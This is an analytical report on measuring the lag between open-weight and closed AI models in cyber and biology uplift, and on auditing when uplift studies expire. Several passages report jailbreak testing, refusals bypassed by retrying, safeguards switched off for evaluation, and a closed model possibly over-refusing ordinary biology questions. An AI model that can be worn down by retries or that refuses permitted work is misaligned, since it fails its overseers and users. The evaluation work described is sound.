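AISI and CAISI looked for the closed model that GLM-5.2 most resembled and counted the months between the two release dates. If the two models are equally capable, this gives both the lag and the time to match. The method measures the lag on the day an open-weight model is released, when the lag is shortest, whereas Epoch's general figures are averages over many days. By the time AISI's analysis appeared in July, GLM-5.2's lag was already longer than in June.

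Results also depended on the length of the task. On the 70 short tasks, AISI gave each model five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February, at all four levels of difficulty. However, only eight of the tasks were at the expert level, so each counts for 12.5 percentage points, and two models could easily get similar scores there by chance.

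AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks without human help. Attacking one of these networks takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, ending about where the older Opus 4.5 did. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier. AISI's overall range of 4 to 7 months therefore describes GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek's model. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track during a long task. The networks also had no active defenders.

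Private benchmarks produce longer gaps than public ones. Epoch thinks this is plausibly because open-weight developers work harder at raising their scores on public benchmarks. CAISI's results fit this explanation. On SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of software repairs, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, the scores were 41.7% and 78.0%. Part of the contrast may be that the public test is easier, which leaves less room for high scores to differ. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test. An attacker's problem is unlikely to appear in a public benchmark, so the longer gaps from private benchmarks are probably the better guide to uplift.

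The gap also varies by field, but not consistently. CAISI found a smaller gap in cyber than overall, while Epoch found a larger one. The two bodies used different tests, rules and dates, so their results don't contradict each other, but they also don't provide a standard correction for estimating the cyber lag from a general one.

It is unclear whether the gap is shrinking. AISI's 2026 result is an improvement for open-weight models over the lags of 6 to 10 months it found in internal tests from January to September 2025, but Epoch's general average rose from three months to four. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The Decoder reported that when AISI and CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, it beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind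 the leading US models on offensive cyber tasks.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also gives a general gap of four to eight months, but AISI took this figure from external data, so it deserves less weight than AISI's name might suggest. Counting it alongside other organizations' estimates may mean counting the same evidence twice.

### Why biology needs its own measurement

The estimates above describe cyber skills or mixtures of many skills, and AISI states that its results support no inferences about other capabilities. That warning is well founded for biology, where the gap could be longer than in cyber for two reasons. First, a developer can check automatically whether a program runs or an attack succeeds, and can train a model on millions of such attempts, while checking laboratory advice may take weeks of work with living cells. Second, a developer can leave dangerous biology out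 of the training data while keeping all the code. The biology gap could also be shorter, if open-weight and closed models learned most of what they know about biology from the same published papers.

In the biology test in CAISI's report, GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive questions than the US models did, and in more detail. The test measured only whether a model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether its answers were correct, so a model that confidently recommended the wrong procedure could score highly. The result shows how readily GLM-5.2 answers such questions, but it does not show whether a novice would get further with it than with search.

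Benchmarks of biological knowledge have a different weakness. RAND, a US research institute, found that many biology benchmark tasks no longer discriminate between models, because capable models all get them right or all fail. CAISI's figures for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, show what this does to a comparison:

| Model | GPQA Diamond (public) | PortBench (private) |
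|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 91.4% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | 90.4% | 43.8% |
| Opus 4.8 (closed) | 90.9% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| Mythos Preview (closed) | 92.9% | 80.1% |

Each GPQA score has an uncertainty of about 2 points, so the test can't separate GLM-5.2 from Opus 4.8, and someone who relied on it would conclude that the gap had closed. The two models score 19 points apart on PortBench. PortBench tests programming, so it can't measure the gap in biology, but it shows that two models can tie on a nearly saturated test and differ widely on a harder one. A lag calculated from GPQA would be meaningless, because many closed models of different ages have roughly the same score and chance determines which of them counts as the first to reach it.

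Knowing that an open-weight model and a closed model both outperform human experts doesn't help to rank them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments.

OpenAI's August 2025 comparison of gpt-oss-120b with its own closed model came closer to what an uplift study needs, because it covered practical troubleshooting. But the small gap it found comes from a single test, which OpenAI ran when it was about to release gpt-oss-120b, and both open-weight and closed models have advanced since.

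Laboratory work also involves visual tasks, such as examining cells under a microscope or reading faint bands on a gel. Epoch tested a distantly related skill by asking models about 60 photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture. The best scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months. Furniture is a poor stand-in for cell culture, but the result suggests that written questions could underestimate the gap on hands-on tasks.

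The safest approach is to test the models on the skill the study examined. For the 2025 laboratory trial, this would mean writing questions about growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, including photographs of typical failures, and having experts grade the answers. The questions should stay private and be hard enough that the originally tested model gets many of them wrong. That model and several open-weight candidates then answer the questions with the same tools, token limits and number of attempts. Several candidates are necessary because the strongest open-weight model in one field may not be the strongest in another.

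Companies retire old models, so a team that wants to make this comparison later should write the questions and record the tested model's answers while the model is still available. The team also needs enough questions. If two models each answer about half of 70 questions correctly, and the team compares only the totals, the margin of error on the difference is around 17 percentage points. Comparing the models question by question usually narrows this margin, but showing that they are equal to within 5 points would still typically take several hundred questions.

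### From a matching score to a usable alternative

Even if an open-weight model passes such a test and equals the model in the study, the moving reference is still unknown, because a person has to find the model, run it, get answers from it and use them correctly.

Hardware is the most obvious obstacle. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on Nvidia H200, B200 and B300 chips, which are made for data centers. It used a compressed version of the model and checked that the compression did not significantly reduce performance. Someone with an ordinary gaming computer would need a much smaller model. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. An attacker who uses only a home computer could therefore have to wait several months longer for a matching model than one who can rent a server.

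Many people don't need to run an open-weight model themselves, because cloud companies host the popular ones and charge by use. Hosting removes most of the technical difficulty and makes an open-weight model nearly as convenient as a commercial chatbot. It also lets the hosting company filter requests or close accounts. CAISI cautions that results from such services may differ from its own, especially in tests of safeguards, so a team should record whether its reference is a hosted model or a private copy.

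Open-weight models tend to be cheaper to run. At advertised prices, AISI found that a full-length run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one run with Opus, an attacker could buy about 70 with DeepSeek's model. Benchmarks usually compare models at an equal number of attempts, so they don't reflect this advantage. Extra attempts are valuable in hacking because the attacker sees at once whether an attack has worked, though they don't help if the model gets stuck at the same step every time. In a biology laboratory, each failed attempt can take weeks, so cheap answers help much less.

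A model can also be useful to an attacker despite a long lag. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Mozilla's security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. It did so after Mozilla had published the fixes but before users received them. The model was six to seven months behind the frontier on Epoch's cyber index at the time.

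Refusals can make the open-weight model either a worse or a better alternative. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, even when CAISI used published jailbreaks. It refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop an attack step by step without stating a malicious purpose. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, and AISI got past this by retrying a few times. These refusals mainly slow down users who can't remove the safeguards and don't know where to find a copy without them.

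Capability scores for closed models can exaggerate what the public gets. CAISI switched off the outer layer of safeguards on Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 before testing them. Mythos Preview then scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into attacks, while the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. Outsiders cannot switch off those safeguards, and if the safeguards block most of an attacker's requests, GLM-5.2 may already be the most useful model that attacker can get, despite its lower score.

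User skill affects results with both kinds of model. Novices using a model can score far below the model itself, as they did on one test in the screen-based biology study. The size of this gap can differ between two models with equal benchmark scores, because one may explain a step more clearly, ask for a missing detail or accept a photograph that the other cannot read. A benchmark that gives every model a complete, well-written question doesn't capture these differences.

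Marginal uplift can depend heavily on how many people can get the open-weight model working. In the worked example, people succeed 20% of the time with the first frontier model and 5% of the time without AI. Suppose an open-weight model now matches that frontier model on every relevant test. If everyone can use the free model equally well, the moving reference is 20% and the closed model's marginal uplift is zero. If half of the people never get the free model working and fall back on search, the moving reference is 12.5% and the marginal uplift is 7.5 points, even though the benchmark scores are the same in both cases. A team could narrow this range by giving a dozen novices the name of the open-weight model and an afternoon to get a useful answer out of it.

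## Checking whether a published finding has expired

Without running a new experiment, a reader can often work out how much of an old uplift study still holds. A single result usually supports several claims, which expire at different times.

In the screen-based biology study, novices with models answered about 17% of the questions correctly, and novices with search about 5%. The historical claim is that, in 2025, those models helped those novices with those questions more than search did. If the study was sound, this will always be true. The marginal claim, that the tested models give people help they couldn't get elsewhere, expires once people can get an equally good model for free. The claim about current models, that the latest releases also provide a gain of about 12 percentage points, can expire within weeks because the next release may be better than anything in the study.

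The sentence "AI makes novices four times as accurate" could express any of these claims. Anyone relying on it has to decide which claim they need and then check that one.

### The audit in five steps

1. List the models that participants used, with their release dates and the dates of the sessions (not the publication date). Note anything that affected what the models could do, such as web search, image uploads and safeguards.
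2. State the control condition, including what the researchers blocked and whether staff helped anyone.
3. Write out the exact claim in a sentence that gives the participants, the task, the result in each group and the margin of error. If the abstract contains only a ratio, look for the two success rates behind it.
4. Find out whether an open-weight model now equals the tested models on a relevant measure. Record the measure and the date of the match.
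5. Decide which of the claims survive.

The fourth step takes the most judgment. The best evidence would come from people doing the study's task with the open-weight model. Without that, an auditor can compare how the models themselves answer the study's questions, or how they score on a private benchmark of the same skill. A general index is weaker evidence, but it's often the only evidence available.

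When a study offered several models, the open-weight model has to match the strongest one participants used for much of the work. For example, Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the screen-based study, and only 11% of participants used it. An open-weight model as capable as OpenAI's o3 would therefore be a reasonable equivalent.

If such a model exists and the people in question can use it, the marginal claim has expired. If nobody has made a relevant comparison, the auditor should write "unknown" rather than "still valid". The claim about current models expires as soon as there is good reason to think people would get a different result with newer models, or with new tools built around the old ones, regardless of any open-weight releases.

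The first three steps concern a finished study, so one careful reader can do them for everyone. The results of the last two need a date, since the next open-weight release may change them.

### A gain that free models may now provide

Zhang and colleagues let the model group in the screen-based study choose among o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several others. Participants could also use Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes long reports.

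The claim is narrower than the abstract suggests. Ten people without a science background did the written and multiple-choice tasks over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people, who had science backgrounds and could program, did the coding tasks, usually one each. Alternating the conditions removes the effect of differences in ability among the ten, but the ten may still have been unusually good or bad at using chatbots. The historical claim is therefore sound for this small group but less certain for novices in general. As the commentary *Novice Uplift?* points out, 17% is still a low level of competence.

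For the fourth step, the easiest evidence to find is Epoch's general index, on which the open-weight Kimi K2.5 passed o3 in January 2026. The evidence from biology is more limited but supports the same conclusion. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra reports that her team tested a few open-weight models and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. She gives no scores or model names, but if she was comparing them with 2026 frontier models, they should easily match closed models from early 2025.

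*Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post, describes a much less formal comparison. Several models wrote reports on a method for removing human cells from patient samples, and an expert in molecular biology graded them. The open-weight Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each got 85%, while the closed Claude Opus 5 got 75%. Kimi K3 also got 75% on a lower effort setting, so the setting made as much difference as the model. One question and one grader aren't enough to establish that open models match closed ones in biology, but the effect of the setting shows why an auditor should note the settings used.

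In the same comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. This refusal is a reason to separately recheck another result from the screen-based study, in which 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' 2025 safeguards. If the newest closed models now refuse many ordinary biology questions, a novice may get more help from a somewhat less capable open-weight model.

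The marginal claim has therefore probably expired, at least for people who can use a hosted open-weight model. This would be fairly easy to check, because the tasks are done on a computer and Zhang and colleagues recorded how well the closed models did on their own. The owners of the question sets could give current open-weight models the same questions and compare the scores.

Until someone does this, the 12-point figure is probably too low for the newest models and much too high as an estimate of what the 2025 models add over today's free ones.

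### Studies too small to say much

The Los Alamos pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, had ten participants. All worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research center, but had no experience in a wet lab, where people handle cells and chemicals. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five could use only the internet. Over three days, they tried to make *E. coli* bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin.

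On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with the model and three without. If the model made no difference, a first-attempt result at least this favorable to it would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the control group had occasional expert help as well as the internet. The pilot describes its results as consistent with uplift and calls for studies with more participants, and the data don't support a much stronger conclusion.

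An open-weight Qwen model passed o1 on Epoch's general index in July 2025, five months before the paper's date of December 15. By that measure, any claim about o1's marginal uplift had expired by the time the paper came out. The comparison is inexact because the participants used o1 with its "deep research" mode, and someone with the Qwen model would have needed a comparable search tool.

The team's observations during the work may be more useful than the success rates, but they can become outdated just as quickly. While planning the study, the team let volunteers use a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech. Its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. A report based on that version would have described a serious obstacle, but the problem seemed to disappear when the team switched to o1. Participants then complained that o1's long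 answers slowed the work down.

AI developers also run small trials for their own safety reports. Zhang and colleagues describe trials in which Anthropic measured how much Claude 3.7 and then Claude 4 helped novices with a task about acquiring biological weapons. The trials showed notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to give Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards. When a developer tests successive models, each model needs its own audit, because an open-weight model may have matched the older one but not the newer one. The change in uplift from one model to the next is a separate claim, which holds only if the task, participants and grading stayed much the same.

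### Why null results expire too

The 2025 laboratory trial shows why a finding of no uplift can go out of date, even though such a finding contains no gain for free models to catch up with.

The trial began on June 26, 2025. At the start, the model group could use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous conversations, so the trial is a better guide to an open-weight model of the same ability than to the chatbots the companies sold at the time.

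On the main measure, finishing all three central steps, the success rate of the group with models was 0.79 times that of the comparison group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The comparison group's rate was 6.6%, so the trial is compatible with models reducing that to about 2% or raising it to about 17%. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, explains that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. It concludes with some confidence that the models had no large effect, but says that measuring the effect precisely would take a larger sample.

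The null result is moderately good evidence against the gain that biologists and experienced forecasters expected, and weak evidence against a smaller one. They had predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them, an odds ratio of about 2.7. According to Hong and colleagues, the trial had a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, but only about half that chance of detecting a doubling.

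The null result also applies only to finishing the work. The trial divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with AI access had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. People in that group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. In a statistical model of participants' progress, the probability that AI access helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The models of mid-2025 probably helped novices get further, but did not clearly help more of them finish.

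How long the null result lasts depends on why people failed. Rodriguez and colleagues report that, after the trial, some people thought the result confirmed the importance of tacit knowledge, the know-how people acquire only through practice, while others thought the models weren't good enough yet. If tacit knowledge was the main obstacle, improving the written advice would change little and the null result could remain a good guide for years, but if the problem was mainly bad advice, the result could expire as soon as the advice improved.

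Some of the trial's data support the first reading. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model, which makes sense if beginners need to watch someone do the work. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models also came to think the models had helped less. On the other hand, more than half of the comparison group learned to grow human cells without AI or a teacher, and cell culture was supposed to be a clear example of a skill people can't learn that way.

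The conversations with the models provide more direct evidence, but reading them takes work. METR (2026), a research organization whose staff includes one of the trial's authors, asked how to find wrong advice in hundreds of pages of text. Rodriguez and colleagues, of SecureBio and RAND, looked for wrong advice on one part of the DNA task. Participants had to choose the right pieces from a bank of 17 DNA fragments and pick a method for joining them into two plasmids (small rings of DNA). This part requires no manual skill and has a checkable answer.

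The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials as having requested the correct ones. Only 12 people went on to make both plasmids, so most seemed to have failed at the laboratory bench. But many of the 56 had requested several fragments, only some of which were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt, and found that 27 people had used the wrong fragments and another four the wrong method. That left 29 of the 60 who could have succeeded.

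From these figures, it is possible to sort all 77 people in the model group by how far they got:

| Outcome of the DNA task | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong fragments or method | 31 |
| Had a workable plan but failed in the laboratory | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Almost half of the 65 people who failed had a plan that could not have worked. Among those with a workable plan, 12 of 29 (41%) succeeded at the bench, whereas the original count implied 21%. The models may not have caused all 31 bad plans, since some people may have ignored good advice or left out information the model needed. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice and handled poorly written questions badly. DNA assembly was also the only one of the trial's five tasks on which the comparison group had the higher success rate.

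If a better model had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have made the plasmids instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because those who found the right plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory. If the number who finished all three central steps had also doubled, from four to eight, about 10% of the group with models would have finished them, compared with 6.6% of the group without. A trial of this size could not have distinguished that difference from chance. Even a large improvement in the advice on one step could therefore leave the headline result looking the same.

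Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle low-quality questions much better. The second improvement may matter as much as the first, because novices will keep asking vague questions and could now get more help without becoming better at using AI.

The null result was also reassuring about open-weight models that were about as capable as the ones tested. But by April 2026, two months after Hong and colleagues published, open-weight models had passed both o3 and GPT-5 on Epoch's general index. Although the index doesn't measure laboratory advice, people can now download models that may well be better than the ones in the trial, and the null result isn't reassuring about those.

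People who rely on an expired positive finding tend to overestimate what the old model adds beyond free alternatives. An expired null result is more likely to make them underestimate what current models can do, including the free ones. The second mistake seems more dangerous when someone is deciding whether a new model needs safeguards.

An auditor can estimate how durable a null result is by looking at where people failed. If most of them failed after receiving correct advice, better advice is unlikely to change much. If they failed after receiving wrong advice, the auditor can ask newer models, including open-weight ones, questions from the original conversations. The answers are easy to check for a task like choosing DNA fragments. This test can show that one cause of failure has disappeared, but not how many more people would succeed.

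### A null result against another model

Most null results compare a model with internet search. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published by the AI company Reflection in November 2026, instead compares novices using Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with novices using Kimi K3, which was already available. The trial had ten people in each group, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

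If the task was scored pass or fail, at least five more people would have had to pass in one group than in the other for the difference to be significant. The result makes an enormous advantage for Beam unlikely, but not a moderate one.

This kind of null result stays valid longer. If Beam adds little to what people can do with Kimi K3, it should add even less once a better open-weight model is available. But anyone can modify Beam, and a version with extra training in biology might help novices more than the version Reflection tested, so the finding might not hold for it. An auditor should therefore treat a heavily modified version as a new model.

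The comparison also leaves total uplift unknown, because neither group worked with search alone. Readers who see only "no significant uplift" may assume the comparison was with search, so the control condition comes early in the audit.

### What remains unknown about 2026 models

Both laboratory trials described here used models from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show whether a novice with a 2026 model would do better in a laboratory than one with search. The transcript analysis can't settle this either, because 17 people in the DNA task had a workable plan and still failed, and virus production came after the DNA task.

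Newer models also have weaknesses. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 decisions from real drug discovery and genomics projects. Each agent received the laboratory's records up to a certain point and had to choose the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but each met only about 41% of the grading criteria, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments, and their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge to make the right choice. An expert could provide such a hint, but a novice probably couldn't.

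This evidence has limits too. Reilly and colleagues work for a company developing AI for laboratories, and they ran each agent only once per task. The novices in the 2025 trial had to follow an established method, which is easier in some ways than choosing the next experiment in a research project. The low scores are a reason not to assume that the latest models have removed every obstacle, but they don't predict how a new trial would turn out.

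People with some training might also get a different result. Hong and colleagues note that experts can spot incorrect advice that novices may miss, and can ask better questions. The 2025 trial therefore provides little evidence about biology graduates, even for the models of that year. It also supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into individual tasks, so it didn't measure whether anyone could carry out a whole project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models.

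The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes wet-lab trials of more capable models as being in their early stages. Before quoting the 2025 trial as the latest evidence, an auditor should check whether any of these have produced results. As of November 2026, the audit gives the following answers for the studies above:

| Study | Tested models | Open-weight match | Surviving claim |
|---|---|---|---|
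| Zhang and colleagues | o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others | o3 matched on a general index in January 2026; likely in biology, but not confirmed on the study's questions | In 2025, a small group of novices got about 17% of answers right with models and 5% with search |
| Hong and colleagues | Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and others; GPT-5 for the last two weeks | o3 matched in January and GPT-5 in April 2026 on a general index; unknown for laboratory advice | In mid-2025, models did not significantly increase the share of novices who finished; an increase of up to 2.6 times remains possible |
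| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | ChatGPT o1 | Matched on a general index in July 2025 | Ten people's results were consistent with uplift, but too few to estimate its size |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Beam | Compared directly with Kimi K3 | No significant advantage over Kimi K3 with ten novices per group; uplift over search unknown |

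## Deciding when a study should be repeated

Not every expired finding needs a new study. A human trial takes months, and its result can be out of date by the time it is published. Before commissioning one, a team should know whether a quicker check would be enough and whether the answer could change a decision.

### How a finding can expire before publication

Hong and colleagues ran their laboratory trial from June 26 to August 22, 2025, and published the results on February 18, 2026. OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models available from the start, was released 71 days before the first session. The trial lasted 57 days and publication took another 180, so the paper appeared 308 days after o3's release.

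On Epoch AI's general index, open-weight models took 286 days to match o3. The time a finding has left when it appears is:

time left = time to match − (age of the model at the start + length of the study + time to publish)

For o3, this is 286 minus 308, or minus 22 days. What expired was the reassurance that the null result gave about free models. The dates vary widely among the models in the trial, according to Epoch AI's scores:

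| Model in the trial | Open-weight model that passed it | Date | Relative to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Qwen3-235B, July version | July 25, 2025 | 208 days before |
| o3 | Kimi K2.5 | January 27, 2026 | 22 days before |
| GPT-5 | Kimi K2.6 | April 20, 2026 | 61 days after |

Participants got access to Claude Opus 4.1 more than three weeks after the release of an open-weight model that scored higher on a general index. The scores have wide margins of error, and the Claude models may have given better laboratory advice than their scores suggest. Still, if a team waits until publication to check whether its finding is current, the finding may already be out of date.

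Someone who used the average lag of four months instead of the time to match would have expected an open-weight model to equal o3 in August 2025, which was five months too early and while the trial was still running. The time to match isn't known in advance for a new model, but past values give a rough idea. Open-weight models have since matched six closed models. If a study of each had appeared 308 days after the model's release, only GPT-4's would have come out before an open-weight model matched it.

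Publication took more than three times as long as the sessions, so a team that wants a longer-lasting result will usually gain more by publishing faster than by shortening the experiment.

### Calendar rules and event rules

A calendar rule requires a new check at fixed intervals, such as every six months, while an event rule requires one after a specified change, such as the release of a stronger open-weight model.

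Checking every six months would have worked badly for the two closed models that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B passed in July 2024. For GPT-4, the first two checks would have found no open-weight match, and the third would have come almost two months after the match. For GPT-4o, the first check would have come nearly four months late. Checking after each major open-weight release would have led to both checks in July.

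But event rules depend on someone noticing the event. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a publicly available model began refusing far more requests while the researcher's team was designing a study. The developer had updated the model, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. Other changes are too gradual to have a date. Another interviewee expected that a complete novice might show little uplift today and much more after six months of learning to use AI.

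Event rules also leave room for argument, which a fixed interval such as six months does not. A developer that decides for itself whether a change is "significant" has a reason to decide that it isn't.

A sensible compromise is to schedule quick checks and run expensive new experiments only if a check finds a reason to. A quarterly check would suit the recent pace of open-weight releases, since Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 came out 83 days apart. Someone would look up new models, read the latest comparisons and update the audit, which might take an afternoon.

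### What existing rules require

AI companies' safety policies already combine the two kinds of rule, though they apply them to risk assessments as a whole. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the situation on a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analyzed. If it determines that a model it uses only internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

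If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk from AI to be high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that it adds little to that risk, its Risk Report must also compare Anthropic's models and protections with those of relevant competitors. A company in that position would have to revisit that comparison at least twice a year as competitors' models and protections change.

Uplift findings would usually have to be updated without a new human trial, because the laboratory trial took almost eight months from first session to publication, long enough for one to three Risk Reports to come out. Anthropic's policy sets no interval for repeating such trials.

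OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is harder to cite as current practice because version 2 dates from April 2025 and OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, sets an event rule that requires a safety review before a model can advance from research to internal use or from internal use to release. These reviews are tied to the model's own development, so other developers' releases don't trigger them.

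The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also has an event-based rule that matters for open-weight models. Tse and colleagues explain that anyone who modifies such a model becomes its provider if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company assesses and reduces risk under the Code. It describes one company's practice, so a team that has to meet the Code's deadlines should take them from the Code's current text.

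The most specific event rule comes from Tse and colleagues' framework for open-weight models, which calls for "delta evaluation triggers". A developer should retest the affected parts of a model whenever there is a material change in one of the following:

- the training data
- the methods used to refine the model after its main training
- the architecture
- the model's ability to use tools or act as an agent
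- the way the developer releases it

The developer tests only what the change could have affected, but cannot assume that the previous safety assessment still applies. If a company gives an existing model the ability to search scientific databases, it would have to repeat the biology tests but could probably keep its results on fake images. Changing how a model is released also counts as a change, because a model that was safe behind a company's filters may be dangerous once people can download it.

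All five triggers concern the developer's own model. They show when T, the score with the tested model in the equation for total and marginal uplift, needs attention. None of them applies when another developer's open-weight model catches up and changes M. Tse and colleagues ask developers to review periodically whether the overall trend in capabilities should change the release threshold, but they don't say how often.

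None of these documents gives an evidence-based interval for repeating human uplift trials. Paskov and colleagues collected nine groups of solutions from people who run such trials, and none of the groups is a schedule for repeating them. Anyone who proposes "every six months" or "once a year" is making a judgment and should explain the basis for it.

### Four triggers for a new look

A team that relies on an uplift figure can watch for four events that the delta evaluation triggers leave out.

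A study may need to be repeated when an open-weight model matches the tested model on the skill the study examined. A general capability index is good enough for a first warning, and the team can then confirm the match by giving both models private questions on that skill. If the warning is a false alarm, the team loses a few days to testing. Skipping the test and declaring the marginal uplift to be zero could do much more damage, because a company might then relax safeguards that still prevent harm.

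This trigger matters only for figures measured against a baseline that changes over time. In Anthropic's current policy, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covers models that can replace scarce experts a team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, and later open-weight releases can't change that comparison.

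**The comparison group's ordinary tools change.** Hong and colleagues logged what participants searched for, so someone could repeat a few dozen of those searches on an ordinary home computer every quarter and count how many return an AI-written answer. Surveys can also help track this change. In the trial's exit survey, four of the 76 people without models admitted to occasionally using AI tools despite the ban. If a quarter of the comparison group did so in a later pilot, "internet without AI" would no longer describe how people work, even under supervision.

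This trigger can easily produce false alarms, because an AI summary at the top of a page doesn't necessarily help anyone grow cells. Asking a handful of novices to try the task with today's search engine takes little effort. Replacing the control condition unnecessarily is worse, because it would make the new result hard to compare with the old one.

**The tasks no longer separate good from poor performance.** This happens when nearly everyone succeeds or nearly everyone fails. A team can check for this by giving the tasks to an old, weak model and a new, strong one. If both score near the top of the scale, or both near the bottom, the tasks measure differences in ability poorly.

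Scores on the laboratory trial's main measure were near the bottom of the scale from the start, but the groups differed on the intermediate steps. Finer scoring is worth trying first because it can use data the team already has. New tasks need experts to write them and volunteers to test them, which makes this the most expensive of the four false alarms. Some researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested that organizations share a library of tasks to spread the cost.

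**A decision depends on the figure.** An outdated number does little harm until someone uses it. The team should therefore keep a list of the policies, risk assessments and planned releases that cite its figure, with the date of each decision. Some dates are predictable, such as that of a Risk Report due within six months. An update is unnecessary if someone then postpones the decision or would have made the same one anyway. An unnecessary update wastes an afternoon if it was a desk check, and most of a year if it was a new trial.

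New experiments are worth considering only when something relevant has changed since the last study and someone needs an updated figure to make a decision.

### Responses from cheapest to most expensive

| Response | Rough cost | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the old data against a new reference | A day or two | Whether the old marginal figure could still hold | How well people do with the new open-weight model |
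| Run models alone on the study's tasks | Days to weeks, plus expert graders | Whether another model's answers are as good as the tested model's | Whether novices can get those answers and use them |
| Add one small human group | Weeks to months | Whether people's performance has changed a great deal | Moderate changes, or how much of a change is due to the model |
| Repeat the whole trial | Most of a year | Uplift from current models over a current comparison group | Uplift from models released afterward |

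Restating a finding requires no new data. In the earlier worked example, once an open-weight model matches the first frontier model, the team can report that the marginal uplift has fallen from 8 points to between zero and 8. That range may be precise enough, and reporting it is better than continuing to quote 8.

Testing the models without human participants can narrow the range of likely uplift, particularly when the open-weight model does badly. If it repeatedly recommends the wrong DNA fragments, novices who rely on it will probably choose the wrong ones too. Good answers are weaker evidence that novices would succeed, because a novice still has to ask the right question, recognize a mistake and carry out the advice.

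These two kinds of evidence diverged in the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues chose the models because they did well on biology benchmarks, yet participants who used them were no more likely to finish than those who didn't. The researchers point out that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask.

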